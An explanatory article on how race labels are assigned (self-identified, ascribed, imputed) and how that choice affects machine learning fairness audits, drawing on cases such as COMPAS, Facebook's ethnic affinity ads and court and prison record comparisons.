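# Auditing machine learning systems for race: labels assigned by others, labels people choose themselves, and what the choice does to a fairness analysis

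## What a race label records and how fairness measures use it

A fairness audit of a machine learning system compares how the system treats different groups of people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems to rank or sort people. To check whether a system treats racial groups differently, an auditor needs a race label for each person it processed. The label may be the person's own answer on a form, the judgement of a police officer or clerk, or an estimate calculated from the person's name and address. These labels agree for many people but differ for some, so the result of the audit can depend on which one the auditor used.

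### Race as a classification

The US National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defined race as "a sociopolitical construct conceived to describe and categorize people hierarchically", and added that it varies across historical, political and geographic contexts. *Aspects of Measuring Race* (Smith, 2001) pointed out that there is no genetic test for race and that countries define racial categories differently. American law and custom traditionally counted anyone with known African ancestry as Black (the "one-drop rule"), while Brazilians have long recognised many separate groups of mixed ancestry and taken social class into account as well.

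Racial categories also change within one country. The 1930 US census had a separate race category for Mexicans. The 1940 census dropped it, and according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990*, officials then revised the 1930 figures to include the same people in the white total.

Calling race a social construct does not mean that it is unreal. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) stress that a social construct can have very material effects, and they reject the idea of measuring inequality without racial categories. For an auditor, the practical consequence is that a race label records an act of classification, made by a particular person on a particular date from a particular list of options.

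The date of a race label matters because a person's recorded race can change. Saperstein and Penner, in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, used two decades of data from a national survey that followed the same people. They found that recorded race can change in response to changes in social position, with similar patterns whether respondents classified themselves or someone else classified them. A ten-year-old label may therefore differ from the one that the same person, or the same clerk, would give today.

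### The dimensions of race

The sociologist Wendy Roth argues that the word "race" stands in for several correlated but distinct variables. In *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016), she lists racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry, and warns that findings of racial inequality can change significantly with the dimension a researcher uses. An audit can combine the first two as self-identified race, which leaves five dimensions.

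Dana Reyes, an invented person, shows how much the five can differ. Dana's mother has two Black American parents. Dana's father has an Irish American mother and a Filipino father, who passed down the surname Reyes.

Self-identified race is the category or categories that Dana chooses. Roth splits it into racial identity and self-classification because the answer depends on the form. Dana's racial identity is "Black and Filipino", the answer Dana writes to an open question. On a form that allows only one box, Dana ticks "Black", which is self-classification.

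Ascribed race is the category that someone else assigns, and Roth's term for it is observed race. It may rest on appearance alone, or on what comes out in an interaction, such as an accent or a surname. A traffic officer looks at Dana, sees "Reyes" on the driving licence and records "Hispanic". (US federal statistics long treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, separate from race, but some police records list it alongside the races.)

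Reflected race is the race Dana believes other people take Dana to be. Surveys measure it with a question such as "What race do most people think you are?", and some recent ones specify a stranger passing in the street. Dana would answer "white", though the officer's entry suggests Dana may be mistaken. The National Academies committee notes that reflected race can stand in for ascribed race in an online survey, where no interviewer sees the respondent, but that it can differ from both what others actually perceive and how the person self-identifies.

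Phenotype means visible bodily features such as skin colour, hair texture and the shape of the eyes, nose or lips. A researcher can measure these without naming a race. Dana's skin might score 4 on the kind of ten-point colour card that survey interviewers use, and a spectrophotometer, which measures the light reflected from the skin, would give a more precise figure. The score does not determine her racial category, because two people who both score 4 may tick different race boxes on a form, and similar skin colours have evolved separately in different populations.

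Ancestry is descent, which in Dana's case is Black American, Irish and Filipino. Accounts of a person's ancestry can differ. The ancestors a family remembers may not match those in its birth and marriage records, and because of how DNA recombines over generations, people can have ancestors from whom they inherited no DNA. When Hanna and colleagues adapted Roth's scheme for fairness research, they left ancestry out, citing geneticists' and sociologists' criticism of using "race" to describe genetic ancestry.

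When nobody has recorded race, an auditor can try to estimate it. Imputed race is a prediction of one of the five dimensions, normally self-identified race, because the usual formulas rely on census tables in which people classified themselves. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for instance, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Dana's Spanish surname would push the estimate towards "Hispanic", even though Dana never ticks that box.

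### How the US census moved to self-identification

For most of its history, the US census collected ascribed race. Through 1950, enumerators went door to door and decided each person's race mainly by looking. In 1950, according to Science News, they were told to assume that relatives in a household shared the race of the person who answered their questions, unless they learned otherwise. If someone had one white parent and one parent of another race, enumerators usually recorded the race of the parent who was not white.

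*Nonwhite Population by Race*, a Census Bureau report on the 1960 census results, describes that census as the first in which most respondents had an opportunity to classify themselves by race. According to IPUMS's *1960 Census* documentation, the Bureau mailed each household an "Advance Census Report" to fill in without help. Enumerators then collected these forms and copied the answers onto machine-readable sheets. If a household had left the form blank or made mistakes, the enumerator interviewed its members instead.

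Accounts differ slightly on when the census completed the change to self-identification. The Bureau's later historical paper describes a mixture of direct interview and self-identification in both 1960 and 1970, and self-identification alone from 1980. Pew Research Center's *Race and the Census* treats 1960 as the only transitional year and describes self-identification as "fully in place" from 1970. The Bureau's dating seems safer because it allows for the households that enumerators were still interviewing in 1970. Both accounts are consistent with ascribed race dominating until 1950 and self-identified race from 1970 or 1980 onwards. Since 2000, respondents have been able to choose more than one race.

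Sources agree less about the motive. Science News describes the move away from enumerators as a way to save money. Hanna and colleagues connect it to the discovery that earlier censuses had badly undercounted non-white people, and to pressure from the civil rights movement. Both could be true. Several scholars cited by the National Academies committee have observed that the timing was awkward, because the census stopped recording how others saw people at about the time the government began using its race data to fight discrimination.

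The Bureau found little evidence in 1960 that self-enumeration had shifted the totals for the major categories, although the sociologist Matthew Snipp, whom Hanna and colleagues quote, called the procedural change a "fundamental redefinition of race". The Bureau accepted that enumerators would have recorded a different race for some people, especially in families with mixed marriages, but thought that these differences might largely have cancelled out. American Indians were the likely exception. Enumerators had been failing to identify those who lived off the reservations, and the Bureau thought that self-enumeration might have made the count more accurate.

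Two kinds of label can produce nearly the same totals for a population and still disagree about many individuals, because the disagreements cancel out. This matters little for a census table, which reports totals, but it is a bigger problem for an audit, which matches each person's label to what the system did to that person.

Even when people identify their own race, the Census Bureau still influences what is recorded. The options on the form follow federal standards on race data, and officials code the answers. In 1970, if someone did not report being white but wrote in an entry that suggested "Indo-European stock", the Bureau counted that person as white. The number of Americans recorded as multiracial rose from about 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and the National Academies committee attributes the increase mostly to changes in how the Bureau captured and coded responses.

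### The fairness measures

Most of the systems that fairness researchers study are supervised, meaning that a developer trains them on past cases whose outcomes are known. Benthall (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, a paper written with the sociologist Bruce Haynes, sets out the usual notation. Take a system that decides on loans:

- X is the information about each applicant, such as income and existing debts.
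- Y is the outcome of interest: 1 if the applicant repays (or would repay) the loan, 0 if not.
- Ŷ is the system's prediction, here treated as its decision: 1 for approval, 0 for refusal.
- A is the group label, for example 0 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

A need not be among the inputs X. The auditor needs it all the same, in order to compare the groups.

Demographic parity holds when the system approves the same share of each group:

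P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". The left-hand side is the probability of approval among people for whom A is 0. An auditor estimates it by dividing the number of approvals in that group by the number of applicants in it.

Exact equality is rare, so auditors report how far apart the rates are. The selection-rate ratio for a group a divides its approval rate by that of the best-treated group:

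selection-rate ratio for a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / max over all groups b of P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A value of 1 means the group does as well as the best-treated group. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags values below 0.8.

Both measures ignore Y. A lender might object that the groups differ in how many applicants would repay, and that equal approval rates would then mean refusing good borrowers or accepting bad ones. Equality of opportunity answers this objection by looking only at the people who are truly qualified, those with Y = 1:

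P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two sides.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions, as in this invented example. Suppose 200 white people and 100 Black people apply. Of the white applicants, 120 would repay, and the system approves 100, including 90 of those 120. Of the Black applicants, 40 would repay, and the system approves 36, including 30 of those 40.

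| | White applicants | Black applicants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100/200 = 0.50 | 36/100 = 0.36 | Selection-rate ratio: 0.72 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90/120 = 0.75 | 30/40 = 0.75 | Equal opportunity gap: 0 |

The system fails demographic parity and falls below the four-fifths line, yet it satisfies equality of opportunity exactly. The groups differ in the share of applicants who would repay, and only equality of opportunity allows for that difference. Whether a fairness measure should allow for it is a question of values, since the difference may result from past discrimination. The example also assumes that the auditor knows whether every applicant would repay. A real lender seldom learns this about the people it refused, so Y is often missing for the cases in dispute.

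Lawyers draw a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, for instance by using A as an input to the model and lowering some applicants' scores because of it. Disparate impact means a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group, whether or not anyone intended it.

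All these formulas take A as given. A determines which applicants are counted in each fraction, but the notation doesn't specify whose judgement A records. Dana Reyes counts as Black if A comes from Dana's own loan form and as Hispanic if the auditor fills it in from police records, though the system's decision about Dana is the same either way. Benthall and Haynes observe that researchers in the field generally assume their data are accurate and give comparatively little attention to how A was assigned. Hanna and colleagues similarly object that fairness methods treat race as a fixed attribute of a person.

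The field's best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Using race classifications from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind COMPAS reanalysed the data and defended the tool, and a large technical literature followed. Hanna and colleagues later asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, but he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

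## Three questions to ask of a system: its design, its inputs and its outputs

Benthall and Haynes used two cases to develop a procedure for finding where race enters a system. One involves the Broward County race labels, and the other a Facebook feature that sorted users by "ethnic affinity". The analyst examines how developers designed the software, what data goes into it and what comes out. At each stage, the analyst looks for racial categories and asks who put them there.

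### The procedure

The design question is whether developers made the software blind to race, made it as a "racial project", or made it so that users can pursue racial projects of their own. The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant use "racial project" to mean an effort that both interprets or represents racial identities and distributes resources along racial lines. The US Naturalization Act of 1790 is an example, because it recognised a category of "free white persons" and let only them become naturalised citizens. For Omi and Winant, a racial project is racist if it creates or reproduces domination based on race, anti-racist if it undoes or resists such domination, and otherwise neither.

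For inputs, an auditor asks whether the data contains race labels and, if so, whether someone else assigned them or people chose their own. For outputs, the auditor asks whether the system assigns a race to people or users infer race from what they see. An image search, for example, may return photographs without racial labels, but users will still infer the race of the people in them.

| Question | Answer | Main risk |
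|---|---|---|
| How did developers design the software? | Blind to race | The system learns existing racial inequality and reproduces it |
| | As a racial project | It treats race as a built-in property of a person, and the project may be racist |
| | To enable users' racial projects | Some users' projects will be racist |
| Does the input data carry race labels? | Not explicitly | Other data reflects racial inequality anyway |
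| | Yes, by ascription | Analysts mistake someone's judgement for a fact about the person |
| | Yes, by self-identification | Analysts mistake an answer on one form for a permanent fact |
| Is the output racialised? | Not at all | Unequal results can still follow |
| | The system ascribes race | The labels harden and others can act on them |
| | Users interpret it racially | Critics may blame the system for what users read into it, or miss a cause that does lie in the system |

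More than one answer can apply to the same system. A website might ask users for their race and guess it for those who don't reply.

Benthall and Haynes also say that every race label in the input data should carry a note of who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances. They regard this as sound machine learning practice in general, because different circumstances produce different labels. If officials applied a one-drop rule, more people will be labelled Black and fewer multiracial than if people could tick several boxes themselves. The rule covers self-identified race as well as ascribed race. It does not make the data safe to hold, since someone can always misuse race labels that an organisation collected for an anti-racist purpose.

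### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS appears race-blind in its design, inputs and outputs. Most defendants in Broward County answered a questionnaire when the jail booked them, and the software turned their answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Race was not an input, and the output did not include it.

The risk that Benthall and Haynes attach to blind systems is that they reproduce inequality, and the results in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* are consistent with it. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 805 (45%) as medium or high risk. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, the figure was 349 out of 1,488 (23%). The opposite error was more common for white defendants: COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, against 28% of Black reoffenders. Leaving race out did not equalise the errors, because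 the other information about defendants was correlated with race. (How to test for such proxies is a separate matter.)

Race labels became part of the case only when ProPublica added the sheriff's classifications, which were Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". An analyst therefore has to ask the input question twice, once about the system's data and once about the auditor's. Jeff Larson did not know how the race labels in ProPublica's data were determined, and nobody else in the debate seems to have known either. Hanna and colleagues point out that police records may rely on self-identification, on state records or on what an officer observes, and that one person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction. ProPublica's labels could therefore be ascribed, self-identified or a mixture.

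ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. It did not do a similar check of the race labels.

This does not overturn ProPublica's finding. If the county's clerks had mislabelled some Black and white defendants at random, the two groups would look more alike than they were, and the true gap would be wider than 45% against 23%. An error linked to the outcome would be more worrying, for example if officers were more likely to record an ambiguous-looking man as Black when he had a long criminal record. It is hard to judge how likely that is without a note of who assigned the labels and when.

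Benthall and Haynes conclude that racial bias is far more likely to come from human judgements in producing and interpreting data than from the model itself, and Hanna and colleagues endorse this view. Neither paper measures the two sources against each other, so the conclusion is best read as a reason to examine the labels as closely as the model.

### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories

Facebook's case is almost the reverse, because the company built racial categories into its product without asking anyone's race. Its advertising tool let advertisers include or exclude users with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". As ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reported in October 2016, Facebook assigned the affinity according to the pages and posts that a user had liked or engaged with. ProPublica bought an ad in the housing categories, aimed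 it at people who were house hunting and excluded all three groups. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. (The ad was not itself for housing.)

Facebook said that an affinity was not the same as race, which it did not ask its members about. It also defended excluding groups as a normal way to test marketing. For instance, an advertiser might run an English-language campaign without the Hispanic group and compare it with one in Spanish. But Facebook had listed the affinities under "Demographics", and when ProPublica asked why, the company said it would move them.

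Benthall and Haynes classify the feature as a racial project by design, since Facebook set out to discover and represent its users' racial affiliations. It also enabled users' racial projects, because advertisers could act on the categories as they liked. The inputs were not explicitly racialised, as a "like" carries no race label, but the output was, because the system ascribed race to people. Facebook's defence was therefore accurate about the inputs but insufficient, because an advertiser could exclude people by ascribed race whether or not they had ever stated their own.

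Benthall and Haynes judge that Facebook's own project was neither racist nor anti-racist, which seems generous. Omi and Winant call a project racist if it creates or reproduces domination, and an option to exclude Black users from ads in a housing category could obviously do that, whatever Facebook intended.

In November 2016 Facebook announced that it would disable the tool for ads offering housing, employment and credit, as Fortune (2016) reported. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) described the company's response to such findings as largely piecemeal. Benthall and Haynes cite research that found advertisers could still discriminate on the platform without the racial categories, deliberately or by accident.

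Concern later spread from how advertisers targeted ads to how Facebook's own algorithms delivered them. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* describes a June 2022 settlement under which Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly described or related to a protected characteristic. Meta also built a Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw housing ads. It still had no race labels from users, so it imputed them to measure the racial disparities. Guidehouse, which checked Meta's compliance, reviewed its use of BISG, the surname-and-address formula, with a 50% threshold. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

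The system's design is again "a racial project", this time with an anti-racist aim. In experiments with real ads, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget bought less exposure to ads for opportunities such as housing. The evaluators' alternative increased exposure for every group at a lower cost, which suggests that this trade-off was avoidable.

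### An illustration: a hiring system

In this invented example, Dana Reyes from the previous section applies for a job at a large company. A language model reads Dana's CV, conducts a video interview, and produces a score from 0 to 100 and a short written summary. A recruiter sees the top candidates' names, summaries and a still from each video, and decides whom to invite. The recruiter can also type instructions to narrow the list.

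Applicants can state their race on a separate form, and 800 of the 1,000 do. For the other 200, including Dana, the recruiter watches the video and enters a category.

*Design.* The developer designed the scoring to be race-blind by telling the model to disregard race, but users can still bring race into it through the instruction box. One recruiter might type "no foreign-sounding accents" and another might ask for more graduates of historically Black colleges. An auditor should therefore ask for the log of instructions as well as the scores.

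*Inputs.* The model receives no race label, though Dana's name, face and voice may carry information about race. The audit file contains 800 labels assigned by self-identification and 200 by ascription. If the company stores them in a single column called "race", the auditor can't tell which are which.

*Outputs.* The model assigns no race, but the recruiter may well form an impression of a candidate's race from a name and a face. Benthall and Haynes warn against attributing a user's interpretation to the system. The auditor should compare racial groups twice, first on the model's scores and then on the recruiter's invitations, to see at which step any gap appears.

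A provenance note for Dana's label might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category recorded | Hispanic |
| Who assigned it | The recruiter; Dana left the form blank |
| When | March 12, 2026, two days after the recruiter saw Dana's score |
| Circumstances | Recruiter watched a 20-minute video and knew Dana's surname; did not ask Dana |
| Options available | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Other; one choice only |
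| Reason for collecting it | Annual equal-opportunity report |
| Later recoding | None |
| Other race labels on file | None |

Benthall and Haynes require the entries for who, when and circumstances. The rest reflect advice from Hanna and colleagues, who want researchers to be open about their categories and why they chose them, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible.

The date matters most here because the recruiter classified Dana after seeing the score, so the score could have influenced the label. Saperstein and Penner found that other people's classifications of a person's race shift with that person's social position, which makes this a realistic worry. The auditor could analyse the 800 self-identified applicants separately from the other 200, and ask the company to have someone who has not seen the scores assign any future labels.

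### The dilemma and a proposed way out

The COMPAS and Facebook cases illustrate what Benthall and Haynes see as a dilemma. Systems that ignore race will reproduce the inequality in their data, but designers who use racial categories, even to correct an unfair result, "reify" them, which means treating a social classification as a natural property of people. Benthall and Haynes object to this because they think racial categories are unequal by definition. In their account, American society created the categories to rank people, and segregation maintains them. People assign others to races and then separate them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. This gives the groups different opportunities, and the resulting inequality makes the categories look real to the next generation.

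Their way out is to look for the segregation directly. Sociologists commonly measure it with the dissimilarity index, D:

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in tract i (a small census area), and W and B are the totals across all tracts. The formula takes the share of all white residents who live in a tract, subtracts the share of all Black residents who live there, ignores the sign, adds up the results for every tract and halves the total. Take an invented town with two tracts:

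| | White residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Tract 1 | 800 | 100 |
| Tract 2 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

D = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.25| + |0.20 − 0.75|) = 0.55

A value of 0 means both groups are spread across the tracts in the same proportions, and 1 means they share no tract. At 0.55, 55% of the Black residents (220 people) would have to move from Tract 2 to Tract 1 to match the distribution of white residents.

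Researchers often criticise D because it depends on where officials draw tract boundaries. If the town were a single tract, D would be 0. Benthall and Haynes are more concerned that D requires a race label for everyone. Suppose that 100 of the Black residents in Tract 2 have one white parent, and a different clerk records them as white. Tract 2 now has 300 white and 200 Black residents, and D falls to 0.39, though nobody has moved.

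They therefore propose to find the groups by unsupervised learning, meaning methods that look for patterns in data without labelled examples. The steps are as follows:

1. Describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each tract, and scale the totals so that tracts are comparable.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the combination of features that varies most between tracts.
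4. Score each person on that combination, and put those above a threshold in one group and the rest in another.
5. Use the groups as A, the group label, in an ordinary fairness measure.

Suppose that 20% of people in Tract 1 have darker skin, 20% receive housing benefit and 30% have a parent born abroad. In Tract 2 the figures are 70%, 60% and 30%. With only two tracts, the first component is the difference between them, so the features get weights in the proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The last weight is zero because the share of people with a parent born abroad is the same in both tracts. A person with darker skin who receives housing benefit scores 0.9, a person with darker skin alone scores 0.5, and a person who only receives the benefit scores 0.4. The segregated group contains only people with both features if the threshold is 0.6, but everyone with darker skin if it is 0.45. Benthall and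 Haynes leave the threshold open, so the designer still decides who is in the group.

They sketch a similar method for social networks, which adds up the features of each connected pair of people instead of those of the residents of each tract. They had not implemented or tested either version when they published the paper in 2019. They acknowledge that the groups might not correspond to recognised races. In that case, critics could say that the method fails to address racial inequality, though it might also have discovered a form of discrimination that nobody had named.

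### The case for keeping race

Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem but reject this solution. They argue that people sort each other by race, and that an audit using "race-like" groups instead fails to measure what it is supposed to. The two-tract example supports them. With the threshold at 0.6, a Black resident who does not receive housing benefit falls outside the segregated group. A landlord who turns Black applicants away on sight would still reject that person, but the audit would wrongly count the rejection among those of people outside the segregated group.

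An auditor can use the inferred groups alongside race labels. Benthall and Haynes themselves suggest collecting race labels to check how well their groups match them. Used this way, the method can still detect overlooked groups, but it no longer avoids racial categories.

Hanna and colleagues also doubt that a measure based on where people live would make sense for criminal justice, education or employment, where race works differently. Benthall and Haynes have a better answer to this objection, since a designer could replace tracts with schools or workplaces, or use the network version. The designer would have to know which kind of separation matters in each case, but Hanna and colleagues already want researchers to make that kind of contextual judgement.

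A harder objection to answer is that people will interpret race-like groups as races. Geneticists have warned for years against treating genetic ancestry as race, but customers of ancestry-testing companies still do it. Benthall and Haynes could respond that their groups would change as the local population changed, and so would be less likely to become fixed categories. But a group a computer has assembled partly from skin colour and national origin will probably look like a race to most people who see it.

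Hanna and colleagues would keep race but treat it as several variables, and choose the one that fits the problem. They also advise researchers to ask first whether they need a racial breakdown. They cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had received data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Examining the systems' inputs was enough to reveal that problem, without a race label for anyone.

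### The case for dropping race labels

Contrary to Hanna and colleagues, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning researchers should move beyond categorical race variables, which they say impose American categories on the rest of the world and erase people of mixed race. *Faces in the Machine*, Doh's doctoral thesis, makes the case at greater length and reports a review of 78 papers on fairness and bias from two leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 45 discussed group fairness and 29 used race as a protected attribute. All 29 took their racial categories from existing datasets. The review followed one by Amina Abdu and colleagues, which found that most of the 60 papers they examined did not justify their categories. Abdu (2023) points out that whether researchers detect discrimination depends on how they define the categories.

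Doh's strongest evidence concerns people of more than one race, like Dana. A dataset can force them to choose one race, put them all in a single "mixed" category or count them as "other". Each option loses information, and the last two group together people who may have little in common. Giving every combination its own category quickly becomes unmanageable, because five races produce 31 possible labels. The remaining option is to let people have several labels at once. Doh considers this more accurate but says most fairness methods do not support it.

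That last difficulty is smaller for a basic audit than for training a model. An auditor can calculate the selection rate for everyone who ticked "Black" and for everyone who ticked "Asian", counting Dana in both. The groups overlap, which complicates the statistical tests, but the auditor can still use the selection-rate ratio.

Doh and colleagues want researchers to replace race labels with measurements of the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular setting. The plain-language summary of *Position* mentions skin tone, facial features, spoken language and nationality, and recommends choosing the traits with the affected communities. One example is a study of online recruitment in Switzerland that combined language, nationality and a classification of names. Doh acknowledges that even this study ended in a comparison between two groups. Another option is multicalibration, which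 checks whether predictions are accurate across very many overlapping groups. An auditor could define those groups by the chosen traits instead of race.

Doh has since tried out the participatory side of the proposal at a Brussels workshop with about twenty citizens and community practitioners, which Doh describes in an interview by Rogliano-Aubry in *Exploring in-betweenness in AI systems*. One group redesigned a job-matching system so that applicants would disclose personal data only after the system had matched their skills. This might well reduce discrimination at the first stage, but an auditor could not check that stage unless the employer collected race labels separately.

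The loss of monitoring is the most serious problem with dropping race labels. Doh quotes public health researchers who found that abandoning the term "race" had not led to routine monitoring of the ethnic groups that racism affects. American law also protects racial groups against disparate impact in areas such as employment, and that protection is difficult to enforce without counting the groups. For a related reason, some civil rights organisations opposed letting Americans report more than one race. They feared that the change would weaken them politically, although they did not believe in separate biological races.

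Doh accepts much of this. The thesis calls for abandoning race categories "by default" but concedes they are sometimes necessary, provided powerful outsiders do not impose them or treat them as universal. It also distinguishes using racial categories to document discrimination from treating them as ground truth when building datasets and training models. By that distinction, ProPublica had good reason to compare error rates by race, although it should have found out where the sheriff's labels came from. Training a system to predict those labels from defendants' photographs would be much harder to defend.

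## Race labels in records and datasets, and how often they disagree

To find out where a race label came from, an auditor has to trace it from the person who first wrote it down to the dataset used in the audit. Researchers have done this for court and prison records, patient records and collections of face photographs. They have also compared many of the labels with people's own answers, and how often the two match differs greatly between racial groups.

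### From the arrest report to the prison file

For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2024), Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith interviewed seven people who knew how police, prosecutors, courts and prisons manage their records, and read five sets of official guidelines. Their sources covered only eight states, so practice elsewhere may differ.

The label usually begins in the police incident report, which contains what the arresting officer recorded about the suspect. The police send this report to the jail, the prosecutor and the court, which tend to treat it as the official account of the arrest. (The race labels in the COMPAS data may have taken this route.)

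Court staff sometimes notice that a race entry is wrong, but they have little reason to fix it. They don't consider race relevant to their work, because using it in a case could be illegal, so nobody checks the field for errors. Corrections also usually require formal paperwork. Prosecutors and investigators may hesitate to contradict the police report, since a defence lawyer could then suggest that the police had identified the wrong person.

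Prisons take more care in recording race because a wrong entry could put someone in danger. Staff assess each new prisoner before assigning housing, and they want to know about gang membership, which often follows racial lines. Prisons also keep their own databases, so staff can correct a label without a court filing, although some prisons still copy information from court documents.

The available categories limit what anyone can record. Finlay and colleagues examined data from 23 state prison systems and found that Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and Vermont reported race but not ethnicity, so no prisoners in those states' data are recorded as Hispanic. Some police agencies have also been accused of deliberately misreporting race to hide racial profiling.

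These labels can end up in the census. The Census Bureau increasingly accepts electronic files from prison administrators instead of asking prisoners, so the race it records for a prisoner may be an officer's judgement.

### Comparing the records with census answers

Finlay and colleagues took criminal records from a database run by the University of Michigan and the Census Bureau. The Bureau gives each person an anonymous identifier, which let the researchers look for the same people in the 2000 census, the 2010 census and a file based on Social Security records. They dropped anyone they couldn't match. This excluded many undocumented immigrants, who are disproportionately Hispanic.

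They then built a "composite" race label for each person:

1. They discarded census answers that the Bureau had edited or filled in itself, and all answers from prisons, jails and other group housing.
2. They sorted the remaining answers into six categories. Anyone Hispanic went into one category, whatever their race. The others were white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and a residual category that included multiracial people.
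3. If one category was the most common across a person's sources, they used it.
4. If there was a tie, they chose Hispanic first, then American Indian or Alaska Native, then the residual category, then Asian or Pacific Islander, then Black, then white.

The composite mostly reflects what people or their relatives reported, so it is close to self-identified race. The two are not identical, because one household member often answers for everyone.

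The comparison uses two measures that machine learning researchers normally apply to classifiers. For any group:

precision = people in the group under both labels / people in the group under the agency's label

recall = people in the group under both labels / people in the group under the composite

Precision shows how far an auditor can trust the label "Hispanic" when it appears in the records. Recall shows how many of the people whom the composite counts as Hispanic have that label in the records. The results cover about 1.5 million defendants in ten states and 493,000 prisoners in fourteen, between 2000 and 2019:

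| Group | Court precision | Court recall | Prison precision | Prison recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 95% | 87% | 97% |
| Black | 93% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 16% | 94% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 81% | 38% | 76% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 61% | 28% | 78% | 24% |

Overall, the two labels agreed for 83% of defendants and 90% of prisoners. Mistakes in matching people could have produced some of the disagreement, so the researchers repeated the comparison for sex and found that at least 98% of the labels agreed. They also compared the composite with race labels from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, where applicants or their families generally supply the label. The Medicaid labels agreed with the composite 91–92% of the time, and agreed with it more often than court records did mainly for the groups that courts record badly.

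### How 83% agreement can hide a recall of 16%

White and Black people make up 83.1% of the defendants under the composite. A court that recorded all of them correctly but labelled everyone else white or Black would have an overall agreement of 83.1%, slightly better than the real courts' 82.7%, but its recall for every other group would be zero.

Real courts come fairly close to labeling every defendant either white or Black. For every 100 defendants whom the composite counts as Hispanic, courts recorded about 69 as white, 10 as Black and only 16 as Hispanic. Recall is high for white and Black defendants because one of the two labels is right for them. But the "white" label is less precise, because about 16% of the defendants whom courts recorded as white are Hispanic under the composite.

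*Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) provides evidence that officers can often tell who is Hispanic. At least seven student observers looked at photographs of each of 4,676 people from a dating website and guessed the person's race, with "Latino/Hispanic" among the options. Most observers agreed with the dater's own label for 98% of people who identified only as Black, 93% of those who identified only as white and about 81% of those who identified only as Latino.

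The observers recognised a far larger share of Latino people than the courts recorded, even though the observers saw no names and an officer usually sees a surname. People choose dating photographs carefully, and all the daters lived in or near four big cities, so 81% may be too high an estimate for officers making an arrest. Still, the gap between 81% and 16% is so large that the courts' forms and recording habits probably explain more of it than officers' failure to recognise Latino people. The higher recall in prisons, which have a practical reason to record Hispanic prisoners, supports this.

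Observers did much worse with multiracial people. Of the daters who identified as both Black and white, 59% looked only Black to most observers. Skin colour influenced the guesses more than any other feature. Dark skin led observers to choose "Black", and medium skin led them to choose "Latino".

Local practice also affects accuracy. States with many Hispanic or Native American residents generally record those groups more accurately, but Florida's agencies record fewer than half of Hispanic defendants and prisoners as Hispanic. In Maryland, courts recorded only 56% of white defendants as white.

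Even the labels for Black and white people are sometimes wrong. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2025) found that child protection investigators recorded a race that differed from self-reported race for 8–9% of Black and white children. These errors hid around 24% of the disparity in foster care placements that the researchers judged unwarranted.

### What reweighting did to the imprisonment figures

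Because prison labels are imperfect, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics adjusts its national counts to match two surveys, from 2004 and 2016, in which prisoners reported their own race. Finlay and colleagues instead adjusted the raw counts with their linked data. In 2019, for instance, 8% of prisoners recorded as white and 4% of those recorded as Black were Hispanic under the composite, so they moved those shares into the Hispanic count.

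For 2018, this gave totals of about 516,000 white prisoners, compared with the Bureau's 430,500, and 541,000 Black prisoners, compared with 461,500. The Hispanic imprisonment rate barely differed from the Bureau's. The rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives was on average about 45% higher than the Bureau's from 2010 onwards, and by the late 2010s it was roughly equal to the Black rate.

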